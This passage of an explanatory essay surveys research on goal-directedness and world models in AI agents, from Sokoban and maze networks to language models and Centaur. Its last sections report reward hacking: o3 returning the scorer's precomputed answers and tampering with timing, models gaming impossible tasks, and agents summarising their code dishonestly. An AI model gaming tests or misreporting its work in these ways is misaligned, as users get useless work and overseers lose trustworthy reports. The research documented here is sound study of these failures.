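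People use the term "world model" for anything from learned simulators to video generators, according to Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an approximation, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can also form a sequence, and the length of the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

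The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its regret, or shortfall from the best possible performance, must stay within a limit δ for every goal up to depth *n*:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues extract the world model by giving the agent choices. In simplified form, suppose a handle opens a door with probability 0.7. An experimenter gives the agent the goal of trying the handle ten times and having the door open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. When *k* is 6, "at most" has a 35% chance of success, so a good agent chooses "more than". When *k* is 7, "at most" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches to it. The experimenter can infer from this switch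 that the door opens about seven times in ten, without the agent stating a probability or anyone looking inside it.

If the true probability is *P*, the error of the extracted estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.22 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. So an agent that can handle longer sequences must contain a more accurate model. The model may still be inaccurate for rare events. If the door opened only once in a hundred tries, the limit at depth 101 would be 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of the door opening.

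The proof assumes a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and an agent that sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, and weakened the requirement on how general the agent must be.

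Richens and colleagues also assume that every state can eventually lead to every other. Sokoban breaks this assumption, because no sequence of moves gets a box out of a corner. The Sokoban network also pursues only one kind of goal. So the theorem does not apply to this network and does not explain why it contains part of a world model.

The researchers tried the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error shrank with depth roughly as the formula predicts.

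An agent that aims only at the next step doesn't need such a model. Suppose it wants to open a door immediately and can use either a handle or a button. It has to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can estimate these probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's choices. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to a simple homing torpedo.

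The theorem also leaves open whether an agent uses its model. An enormous table could list the best action for every goal and situation. An experimenter could extract the door's probability from this table by the same method, even though the table only stores responses. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. Webb's implicit map in insects raises the same difficulty. Nobody could train such a table entry by entry, so a capable agent probably does use some of its model. But to show this, researchers have to examine the agent's internal activity and change it, as they did with the Sokoban network.

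### The coin and the cheese

A network can also be competent at something its trainers did not intend. A well-known early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training a network on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. Training had not favoured getting the coin over reaching the end, because both earned the same reward. The mistake became less common when the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels.

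The behaviour of the network trained on CoinRun doesn't alone show that it represented a goal, though it is often described as having learned the wrong one. It could have learned to run right and jump over obstacles without representing the end of the level.

Better evidence comes from a network that Langosco's team trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right-hand corner during training. Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined this network in 2023. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. By writing a false signal into these channels, they could often send the mouse to a square with no cheese, though their control was only partial. Here an internal state represented a place and steered the mouse there,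 much as a stored vector steers an ant to a feeder. The corner seems to have been a competing goal, which nobody could have noticed while the cheese was always near it.

By 2026 these networks were small and old, and later work had gone further. Taufeeque and colleagues could compare the learned preferences of the network they studied with its training reward in detail. The network lost 0.1 points for each move, so the reward favoured short routes. But the activity in its route channels does not weaken as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

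Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They consider the difference between its preferences and the reward harmless in this case. In 2025 they considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents also pursue goals through this kind of internal search.

### Reasons and intentions

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) asks when a trained system counts as an agent. He starts from Dretske's theory, which requires that learning connect an internal state to behaviour because of what the state indicates. He objects that this includes too much. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to answer "panda" because a certain internal pattern goes with pictures of pandas, yet it isn't pursuing anything, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture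 comes next.

Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to what an action makes possible later. Model-free learning can meet this condition. In a common method called Q-learning, a system stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it by

reward + 0.97 × best value in the new situation − old value

where 0.97 is a typical discount for later rewards. Suppose that moving a box out of the way costs 0.01 and leads to a position where the best action is worth 10. If the stored value of the move was 0, the correction is

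−0.01 + 0.97 × 10 − 0 = 9.69

so the system becomes more likely to make a move that earned nothing by itself. On this account, a model-free learner is an agent in a minimal sense. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied is not, because it has not learned, and this would exclude Shakey.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. His earlier paper describes one such program, R-Max. It learns one table of what each action leads to and another of how rewarding each situation is. It then works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the best sequence. Its reason for choosing an action is therefore the result it predicts, and model-free systems have no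 reasons of this kind.

The Sokoban network probably qualifies too, although it searches from both ends and has only part of a model. It sends a box the long way round because the short way would close a corridor. That is a reason for choosing a means, but neither R-Max nor the Sokoban network considers whether the end is worth reaching. Neither can reflect on its reasons, as Dung requires for intentional action. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives modelling even more weight, treating the ability to model what one's actions would lead to as the essential property of any agent.

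Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a system can have intentions without planning. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, by which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A network trained by reward has something like a desire, because its reward function favours some outcomes. Training made an action more likely because it tended to bring about such an outcome, and they treat this history as equivalent to a belief. They add that people also act intentionally out of habit, for example when they lock the front door every morning, usually without deliberating.

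Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since a model-free system cannot predict what its action will do. They suggest another test, also from Duff, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would regard its action as a failure without that outcome. Many trained systems estimate how much reward is still to come, and a sudden drop in this estimate could count as a kind of disappointment. They conclude that we may be able to call such a system intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment.

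The comparison with human habits is the weaker part of Ashton and Franklin's case. A person who locks the door out of habit can usually say what locking it is for, and would stop if the house were about to be demolished. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom they rely, requires that the person has a conscious intention or formed one in the past, and a model-free network may never have had one.

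Inferring a system's goal from its reward function is also risky. The CoinRun network's reward function suggests that its goal was to reach the coin, but the network ran past the coin when Langosco and colleagues moved it. Examining the training environment would not have revealed the mistake, because the coin was always at the end of the level there.

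## A language model finding its way across a grid

The networks that play Sokoban and CoinRun learned their games from reward. A language model can instead get its goal in words, through its prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, and looked for signs of the goal in its moves and internal activity.

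The model had to get from a starting square to a goal square on a grid with walls. The researchers wrote the grid as rows of symbols, with A for the model's position, G for the goal and # for a wall. They explained the symbols in the prompt and instructed the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Before each move, the model received the whole grid, wrote some reasoning, and chose up, down, left or right.

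The model chose one of the best available moves 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Walls affected its accuracy more than grid size did. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves were wrong in the densest mazes.

### Turning the grid and adding a key

A model could do well on some grids merely because it tends to move right or up. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues compared 300 grids with versions that they had rotated, mirrored or flipped along the diagonal, or whose start and goal they had swapped. None of these changes significantly changed how often the model reached the goal or chose a good move. This doesn't rule out a directional habit, though. If the original grids already had goals in all directions, a model that favoured moving right would gain on some rotated grids and lose on others, and its average might stay the same.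 The model's near-perfect play on small grids is better evidence against such a habit.

The researchers also put a locked door between the model and the goal, with a key elsewhere on the grid. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers had explained in the prompt that keys open doors and that the model must go to the key first if a door blocked its path, so it didn't have to work out what the key was for.

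With the door removed, the key was useless. The model usually ignored it, but picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. In another kind of grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, whereas choosing a route at random would give about half. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% on identical grids without a key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

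Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it still contained the instructions about keys and doors. Either way, the key attracts the model a little even when it has no use, as a signal for grain attracts a pigeon. But taking the key is hardly a mistake when the route through it is as short as the other route.

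The prompt gave no reason for reaching G, so none of these tests could show whether the model would give up the goal if the reason for it disappeared.

### Reading a map from the model's activity

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on the activity in one of its middle layers, taken from the few tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the reasoning. Given this activity and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

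The map was about 75% accurate. It usually marked the right square as the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares and often missed walls. The probe's best guess for the position of the goal, or of the model itself, was still less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. This probe was a small network with about a thousand units of its own, so it may have computed part of the map itself. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted numbers, got 39% of squares right.

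When the researchers used activity from just after the reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell to about 60%, but the next move became easier to read. A probe that had to name the next ten moves all at once got the first one right in 66% of cases after the reasoning, compared with 42% before it. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning, when the probe got the first five moves all right in 7% of cases. Guessing at random would succeed in

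0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

of cases, though this is a low bar, because a path across a grid often continues in one direction for several squares. Arghal and colleagues think that the reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the immediate choice of a move.

The researchers then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map. A wrong move can come from a mistaken map rather than a mistaken goal, just as someone trying to leave a building might walk the wrong way because they misremember where the exit is. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map.

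These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. On average, about 87% of the moves were right on the real grid, so the real grid predicts the model's behaviour better than the decoded map does. Between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. Some wrong moves will also look right on a faulty map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on open ground. The researchers got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but each extra position makes more moves count as correct. The model may well have had better information than the probe could read.

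### Decoding and use

Even if the decoded map matched the grid perfectly, that would not prove that the model uses the map. The model's activity may contain traces of the grid simply because the model has just processed it, and those traces may play no part in choosing a route. The grid also stays in the prompt, so the model can draw on the original at any point in its reasoning.

Arghal and colleagues therefore tried editing the model's activity, as researchers had done with the Sokoban network. They took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the model or the goal, so that different moves were correct. They then copied activity from the run on one grid into the run on the other. In 456 attempts that copied activity in a single layer, the model's move never changed.

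Copying all the layers together did change the move, but only at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. This is weak evidence that the model has a map, because copying everything the model has computed about a grid is almost the same as showing it that grid, and copying everything just before the answer may only copy the answer. The failures with single layers don't prove that the model lacks a map either, since it may spread the information over many layers, so that the unchanged layers outweigh a change to one.

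The model did badly when the researchers covered the grid in fog that cleared only around its position. It revisited the same areas and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, did the same, although it did not try to walk through walls. Both models' written reasoning focused on the current position and rarely referred to earlier moves. Much stronger models have come out since.

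### Taxi routes through Manhattan

An earlier experiment had suggested that a network can give good directions without an accurate map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route had an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as north, north-west and east. The networks learned to predict the next turn and never received a map.

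One model learned from the shortest routes between places. When the researchers gave it new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. They then introduced detours by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only 66% of its routes were valid, and with a 10% chance, 6% were.

A network trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better. Even with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, about half its routes were valid. But when Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from its routes, many of the streets ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes could not explain the result. The researchers concluded that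 the network was very far from having learned New York's streets.

Nearly all the turns that these networks predicted were legal, but a network can predict legal turns without having a map. Vafa and colleagues explained why with a version of Connect Four in which the board has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and the players continue until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

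They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. The network trained on random walks passed this test only half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes passed it 10% of the time.

### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reported an accurate map inside the network trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from one layer's activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there.

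The researchers also showed that the network uses this information. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so it should turn north. They subtracted the pattern of activity for that intersection and added the pattern for an intersection one block east of the destination. A network that uses its map should now turn west. In 200 tests, the network made the right move for the new position 93% of the time. When the researchers used random intersections instead, it made that move 8% of the time.

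The network also had a kind of compass, a pattern of activity that indicated the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues set this pattern to north, the taxi drove roughly north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. The map and the compass have separate functions, and the compass comes closer than the map to representing a goal.

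The network made mistakes because it stored over 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlapped. The signal for the taxi's true position grew weak when the taxi had gone a long way and was still far from its destination. The pattern for another intersection could then become the strongest, and the network chose a turn that was legal there but not where the taxi was. Vafa and colleagues' tests produced many such journeys, which were rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position, success in their detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Smaller networks trained on random walks succeeded about 78% of the time, largely because they lost track of the taxi's position less often.

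This network had a good map of the grid but lost track of its own position on it. A desert ant makes a similar mistake when an experimenter moves it.

Beckmann and colleagues' findings overturn the earlier conclusion about the network trained on random walks, but not about the one trained on shortest routes. In the shortest-route network, the researchers could reliably identify only 13% of intersections. It had a working compass, so it could head for a destination without a good map, much as an ant follows her home vector. It found the shortest route 97% of the time, and its weakness showed only when it faced detours.

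### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can attribute goals to a system without finding them inside it. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect a sprinkler to spray water in a fire. If the system is too complicated for that, we can take what he called the *intentional stance*. We suppose that it has certain beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what is rational given them. If the predictions are good, we are justified in attributing those beliefs and goals to it.

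The intentional stance works quite well for GPT-OSS-20B. Anyone can predict most of its moves by assuming that it wants to reach G and knows where the walls are, whereas a list of its billions of weights would be useless for this in practice.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The measure takes the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction assigned to what the mouse did, and subtracts the same figure for a coin toss:

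(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because you can predict its moves just as well from where the cheese is.

A strategy scores lower when its goal is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world, the best strategy's score fell because many other ways of moving would also have led there.

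The measure is based only on behaviour, so under the usual conditions it cannot distinguish a goal representation from a habit. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a false goal may predict behaviour well under one set of conditions but not another. For example, the CoinRun network would have scored well for the goal of reaching the coin only while the coin stayed in its usual place.

The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the highest score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how far a language model aims at the text it produces would not be very informative. They suggest that examining a system's mechanism could avoid some of these problems, though in 2024 they thought behavioural measures were more practical.

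### Ability and effort

A poor result may come from a lack of ability, not from a lack of any goal. GPT-OSS-20B makes more mistakes in mazes, but this doesn't mean that it is aiming at G any less. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

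goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure each one as often as it likes, with some error each time. The researchers first have the model measure a single block as its only task, and use its accuracy to calculate how tall a tower it could build. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model could reach 17 cm by measuring as well as it can, and that its towers average 16 cm. Its score is then

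(16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to reach its full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them.

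The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have trained their models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that measures only once could be trading the prompt's goal off against speed or brevity, as an animal balances food against effort.

Persistence is hard to interpret too. Everitt and colleagues also used how many times a model measured a single block as a sign of its determination, but weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, much as the digger wasp repeats her inspections. The researchers admit that this test doesn't distinguish deliberate behaviour from habit.

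In a forum post titled *GDM paper*, a reader objected that the best models already scored over 95%, which left little room to measure improvement. The reader also said the method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts whose results predict the result of the whole. These problems limit what we can learn about newer models from the block tasks, but they don't affect the main idea that a failure is evidence of weak pursuit of a goal only if the system could have done better.

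### The observer's part

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same run. On Dennett's view, several descriptions can be equally valid if they predict equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system.

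They doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter. Different systems could pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A mouse could also learn to find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. To test whether goals can be read from a network's weights, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

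This experiment is weak evidence against looking for goals inside a network. The small networks only sorted points into groups, so it is doubtful that they had goals, and goals are hard to find in raw weights. Researchers had more success studying the activity of the Sokoban and taxi networks.

It is harder to tell which description of the goal is right. GPT-OSS-20B might be aiming for the square marked G, or only for an answer that fits the prompt. But experimenters can rule out many descriptions by changing the conditions. If they put a yellow stone in the mouse's maze and the mouse runs to it, the mouse was searching for something yellow, and finding cheese was the function of the search. Such tests may never single out one exact description, but people's goals are often vague too, as when someone wants cheese for lunch but hasn't decided which kind.

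Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a maze with no cheese, where MacDermott and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish a searching mouse from a wandering one. Taylor's gold prospector raised the same difficulty for the feedback theory. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial answer, since they describe their score as a measure of evidence and warn that the chosen variables may provide no evidence of a goal the system has.

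Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, rather than trying to measure goals. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that tests on a simple grid would not show, but an observer would still have to decide whether a system's persistence came from a goal or a habit. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the more modest defence that existing measures are useful tools as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

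### A network made of goats

A language model also describes its aims in fluent sentences, which makes it easy to credit it with more than the evidence supports. To warn against this, de Wynter (2026) built and trained a small neural network inside a strategy game (*If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*). A goat standing on grass counts as 0 and a goat on a bridge as 1 (The Decoder, *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*). LEGO or the Greater Boston Area could replace the game, according to the summary in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*. De Wynter takes no side on whether language models have human-like attributes such as understanding, and argues only that researchers who conclude they do could be wrong. 404 Media's *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is 'Age of Empires II'* quotes the lesson as "we anthropomorphise too readily".

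The goats are a useful warning against relying on impressions, but they don't show that a network cannot represent a goal. With enough goats and enough time, somebody could run GPT-OSS-20B in the game, and it would choose the same moves across the grid. If a pattern of activity in the original stood for the goal square and helped to select the moves, a pattern of goats would do the same, because Millikan's standard for a representation depends on how a system makes and uses it, not on its material. An experimenter could test the goats like the taxi network, by moving the ones that seemed to stand for the goal square and checking whether the next move changed.

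## Language models that are told what a task is for

Researchers who had GPT-OSS-20B cross a grid told it which square to reach but not why. People often give a language model the reason as well. A programmer may explain that a program has to run faster because customers are waiting, and a psychologist's instructions usually explain what participants should try to achieve. The purpose is then part of the model's input, so a researcher can change or delete it and see whether the model behaves differently.

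### Centaur and the missing instructions

In July 2025, Marcel Binz of Helmholtz Munich and an international team published a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They trained Meta's language model Llama further on written records of 160 psychological experiments, with over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In one experiment, according to The New York Times (2025), volunteers steered a spaceship in search of treasure. Centaur predicts what a participant will choose next, and it did this well for people whose choices were not in its training data. When the team replaced the spaceship with a flying carpet, Centaur carried its strategy over to the new story, as human volunteers had.

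In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) then tested whether Centaur can predict people's behavior without being told what they were trying to do. They used the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. In one, the participant plants trees in two gardens. The instructions explain that pressing I plants a tree, pressing J rejects it, and the aim is to learn which type of tree grows best in each garden. The rest of the record covers the trees one by one. For example, the participant rejects a leafy tree in the North garden, gets no points, and learns that planting it would have earned 50.

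Liu and Ding altered these records in three ways:

- they deleted the instructions and kept the rest;
- they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained;
- they deleted everything except the sequence of keys that the participant had pressed.

They scored each prediction by the probability *p* that Centaur gave to the key the person actually pressed:

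score = −ln p

A lower score is better. Guessing at random between two keys scores −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and giving the right key a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22. Liu and Ding compared Centaur with cognitive models, which psychologists build by hand, each for one kind of task.

With the instructions deleted or replaced, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and the original Llama on two. With only the keys left, it beat the cognitive models on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions but relies on statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. Xie and Zhu had reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They also found that when they removed the earlier choices from other tasks, Centaur did worse than cognitive models.

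The order to answer J is the weakest of these tests. Centaur has to predict what a person will do, and the record shows that person repeatedly pressing I despite a supposed order to press J, so even a reader who understood the order perfectly would expect the person to keep ignoring it. Deleting the instructions is not conclusive either, because a sentence about the 50 points the participant could have earned still reveals the participant's goal. The test with only the keys is stronger, since a string of I's and J's contains nothing about trees.

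Centaur also predicted better from the original records than from any of the altered ones, so it does use some of the information Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that four tasks were not enough to refute the whole approach, but that the critics had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

### What the models use instead

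Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, carried out a broader test. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, and several of them predicted people about as well as Centaur. They then altered the records of 27 experiments step by step for eight of these models. First they removed the instructions. Next they replaced what the participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". Finally they left only the choices and a minimal list of the available responses. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

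retention = (chance score − altered score) / (chance score − original score)

Suppose a model scores 0.40 on the original records of a task with two options and 0.45 without the instructions. Its retention is

(0.69 − 0.45) / (0.69 − 0.40) ≈ 0.83

On average, the models retained 0.84 without the instructions, −0.12 with the vague phrases and −0.26 with only the choices. A negative number means the model did worse than guessing. A person's earlier choices are therefore not enough to explain the models' success in general, although Oh and Gobet confirmed that such choices explain much of it on the two tasks with sequences of choices that Xie and Zhu had examined.

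Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects, the order carried no information, and shuffling hardly affected the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did affect the predictions. The models seem to have learned in which experiments the order matters.

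These results weaken Liu and Ding's broader charge that the models rely on superficial patterns, but they support the narrower finding that the instructions matter little. The models mostly use what the participant saw and what happened after each choice. They may still have some idea of what the participant wants, because the instructions may only repeat what the rest of the record makes obvious. A better test would keep the trees and the points, change the instructions so that the player with the *fewest* points wins, and have the model predict a new participant's choices before there are any earlier ones to copy. Only a model that used the stated aim would predict that people who know which trees grow well will reject those trees.

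Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the critique but had received no response when it published its article. Their later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), reports that Centaur's further training improved its predictions even on experiments outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence that Centaur did not merely memorise its training data, but it does not show which parts of the records Centaur relied on.

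Even if Centaur used the instructions perfectly, the purpose in them would belong to the people whose behavior it predicts. A naturalist can likewise predict a digger wasp's next step without wanting to fill a burrow with crickets. To find out whether a language model acts on a purpose, researchers have to give it the task itself rather than ask it to predict what people would do.

### Passing the test without doing the work

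Programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents, language models that can read and change files and run programs. The work usually counts as acceptable if it passes an automatic test. The test stands in for what the user wants, much as propeller noise stands in for a ship for a homing torpedo. An agent can sometimes pass the test without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

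METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases of reward hacking from the organisation's tests of AI systems, most involving OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. The program it wrote found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, so it would be useless to anyone who needed a new answer. It also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time.

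An early version of o3 did this kind of thing in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, including in every run of one of them. METR suggests the rate was higher partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in those tasks.

After o3 produced the plan for the fake fast program, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted.

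METR also tried adding sentences to one task's instructions. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to game the test in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. METR expected o3 to notice that the story was contrived, so the model might behave differently if the stakes seemed real.

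People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for a high score, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in the same way. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

By 2026, newer models were doing this less often on some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*, includes tests with impossible tasks, where an honest agent has to fail or give up. The summary gives these rates of gaming:

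| Model | Coding, no warning | Coding, with a warning | Using a computer screen, neutral prompt | Using a computer screen, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The warning nearly halved the rate at which Mythos Preview gamed the coding tasks, so the wording of its prompt did affect its behavior. Opus 4.6 gamed the screen tasks more often with the warning than without it.

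Agents have also become more honest about their code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Fable 5 summarized its code dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. This improvement is separate from taking fewer shortcuts, because an agent can take a shortcut and report it accurately.

Whether models game a task still depends heavily on its difficulty. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that leading coding models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. *EvilGenie* (2025) had found that gaming declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks.

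### Failing to build what the user wanted

An agent that passes the test but misses its point may not have set out to game anything. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a written description of a program and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set of tests then checks whether the features work together, as they would have to in real use. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

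Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was larger for smaller models, and it grew by 28 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it may only reflect a lack of ability, as a poor result may in Everitt and colleagues' block-building task. Combining features is harder than getting each one to work, and gets harder as a program grows. An agent that was sincerely trying to build the whole program could therefore also pass the visible tests, stop too early, and leave mistakes that only the hidden tests would find.

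### Three explanations

If an agent games a test when it could have done the work properly, it may not have represented what the user wanted. Or it may have represented this but not used it when choosing what to do. It may also have considered the user's purpose but given more weight to something else, such as a high score.

Some cases fit the first explanation. *EvilGenie* reports that reward hacking was far more common on ambiguous problems, where an agent has less information about what the user wants. The explanation fits the fake fast program less well, because o3 could say that its plan went against the user's intention. But METR asked o3 about this only after it had made the plan, and the question may have led it to consider the user's intention for the first time.

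A habit would explain some of what METR saw. In one programming task, o3 often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, although there were none to find. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behavior. Since o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, whatever drew it to the loopholes must have come from earlier training. But that training could have given it either a habit of looking for loopholes or a goal of getting high scores, which would also lead it to look for them.

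A simple calculation shows how a purpose could be outweighed. Suppose an agent values a high score at 10 and giving the user a working program at *w*. Honest work succeeds with probability *p* and then brings both, while gaming the test always brings the score alone. The agent will work honestly if

p × (10 + w) > 10

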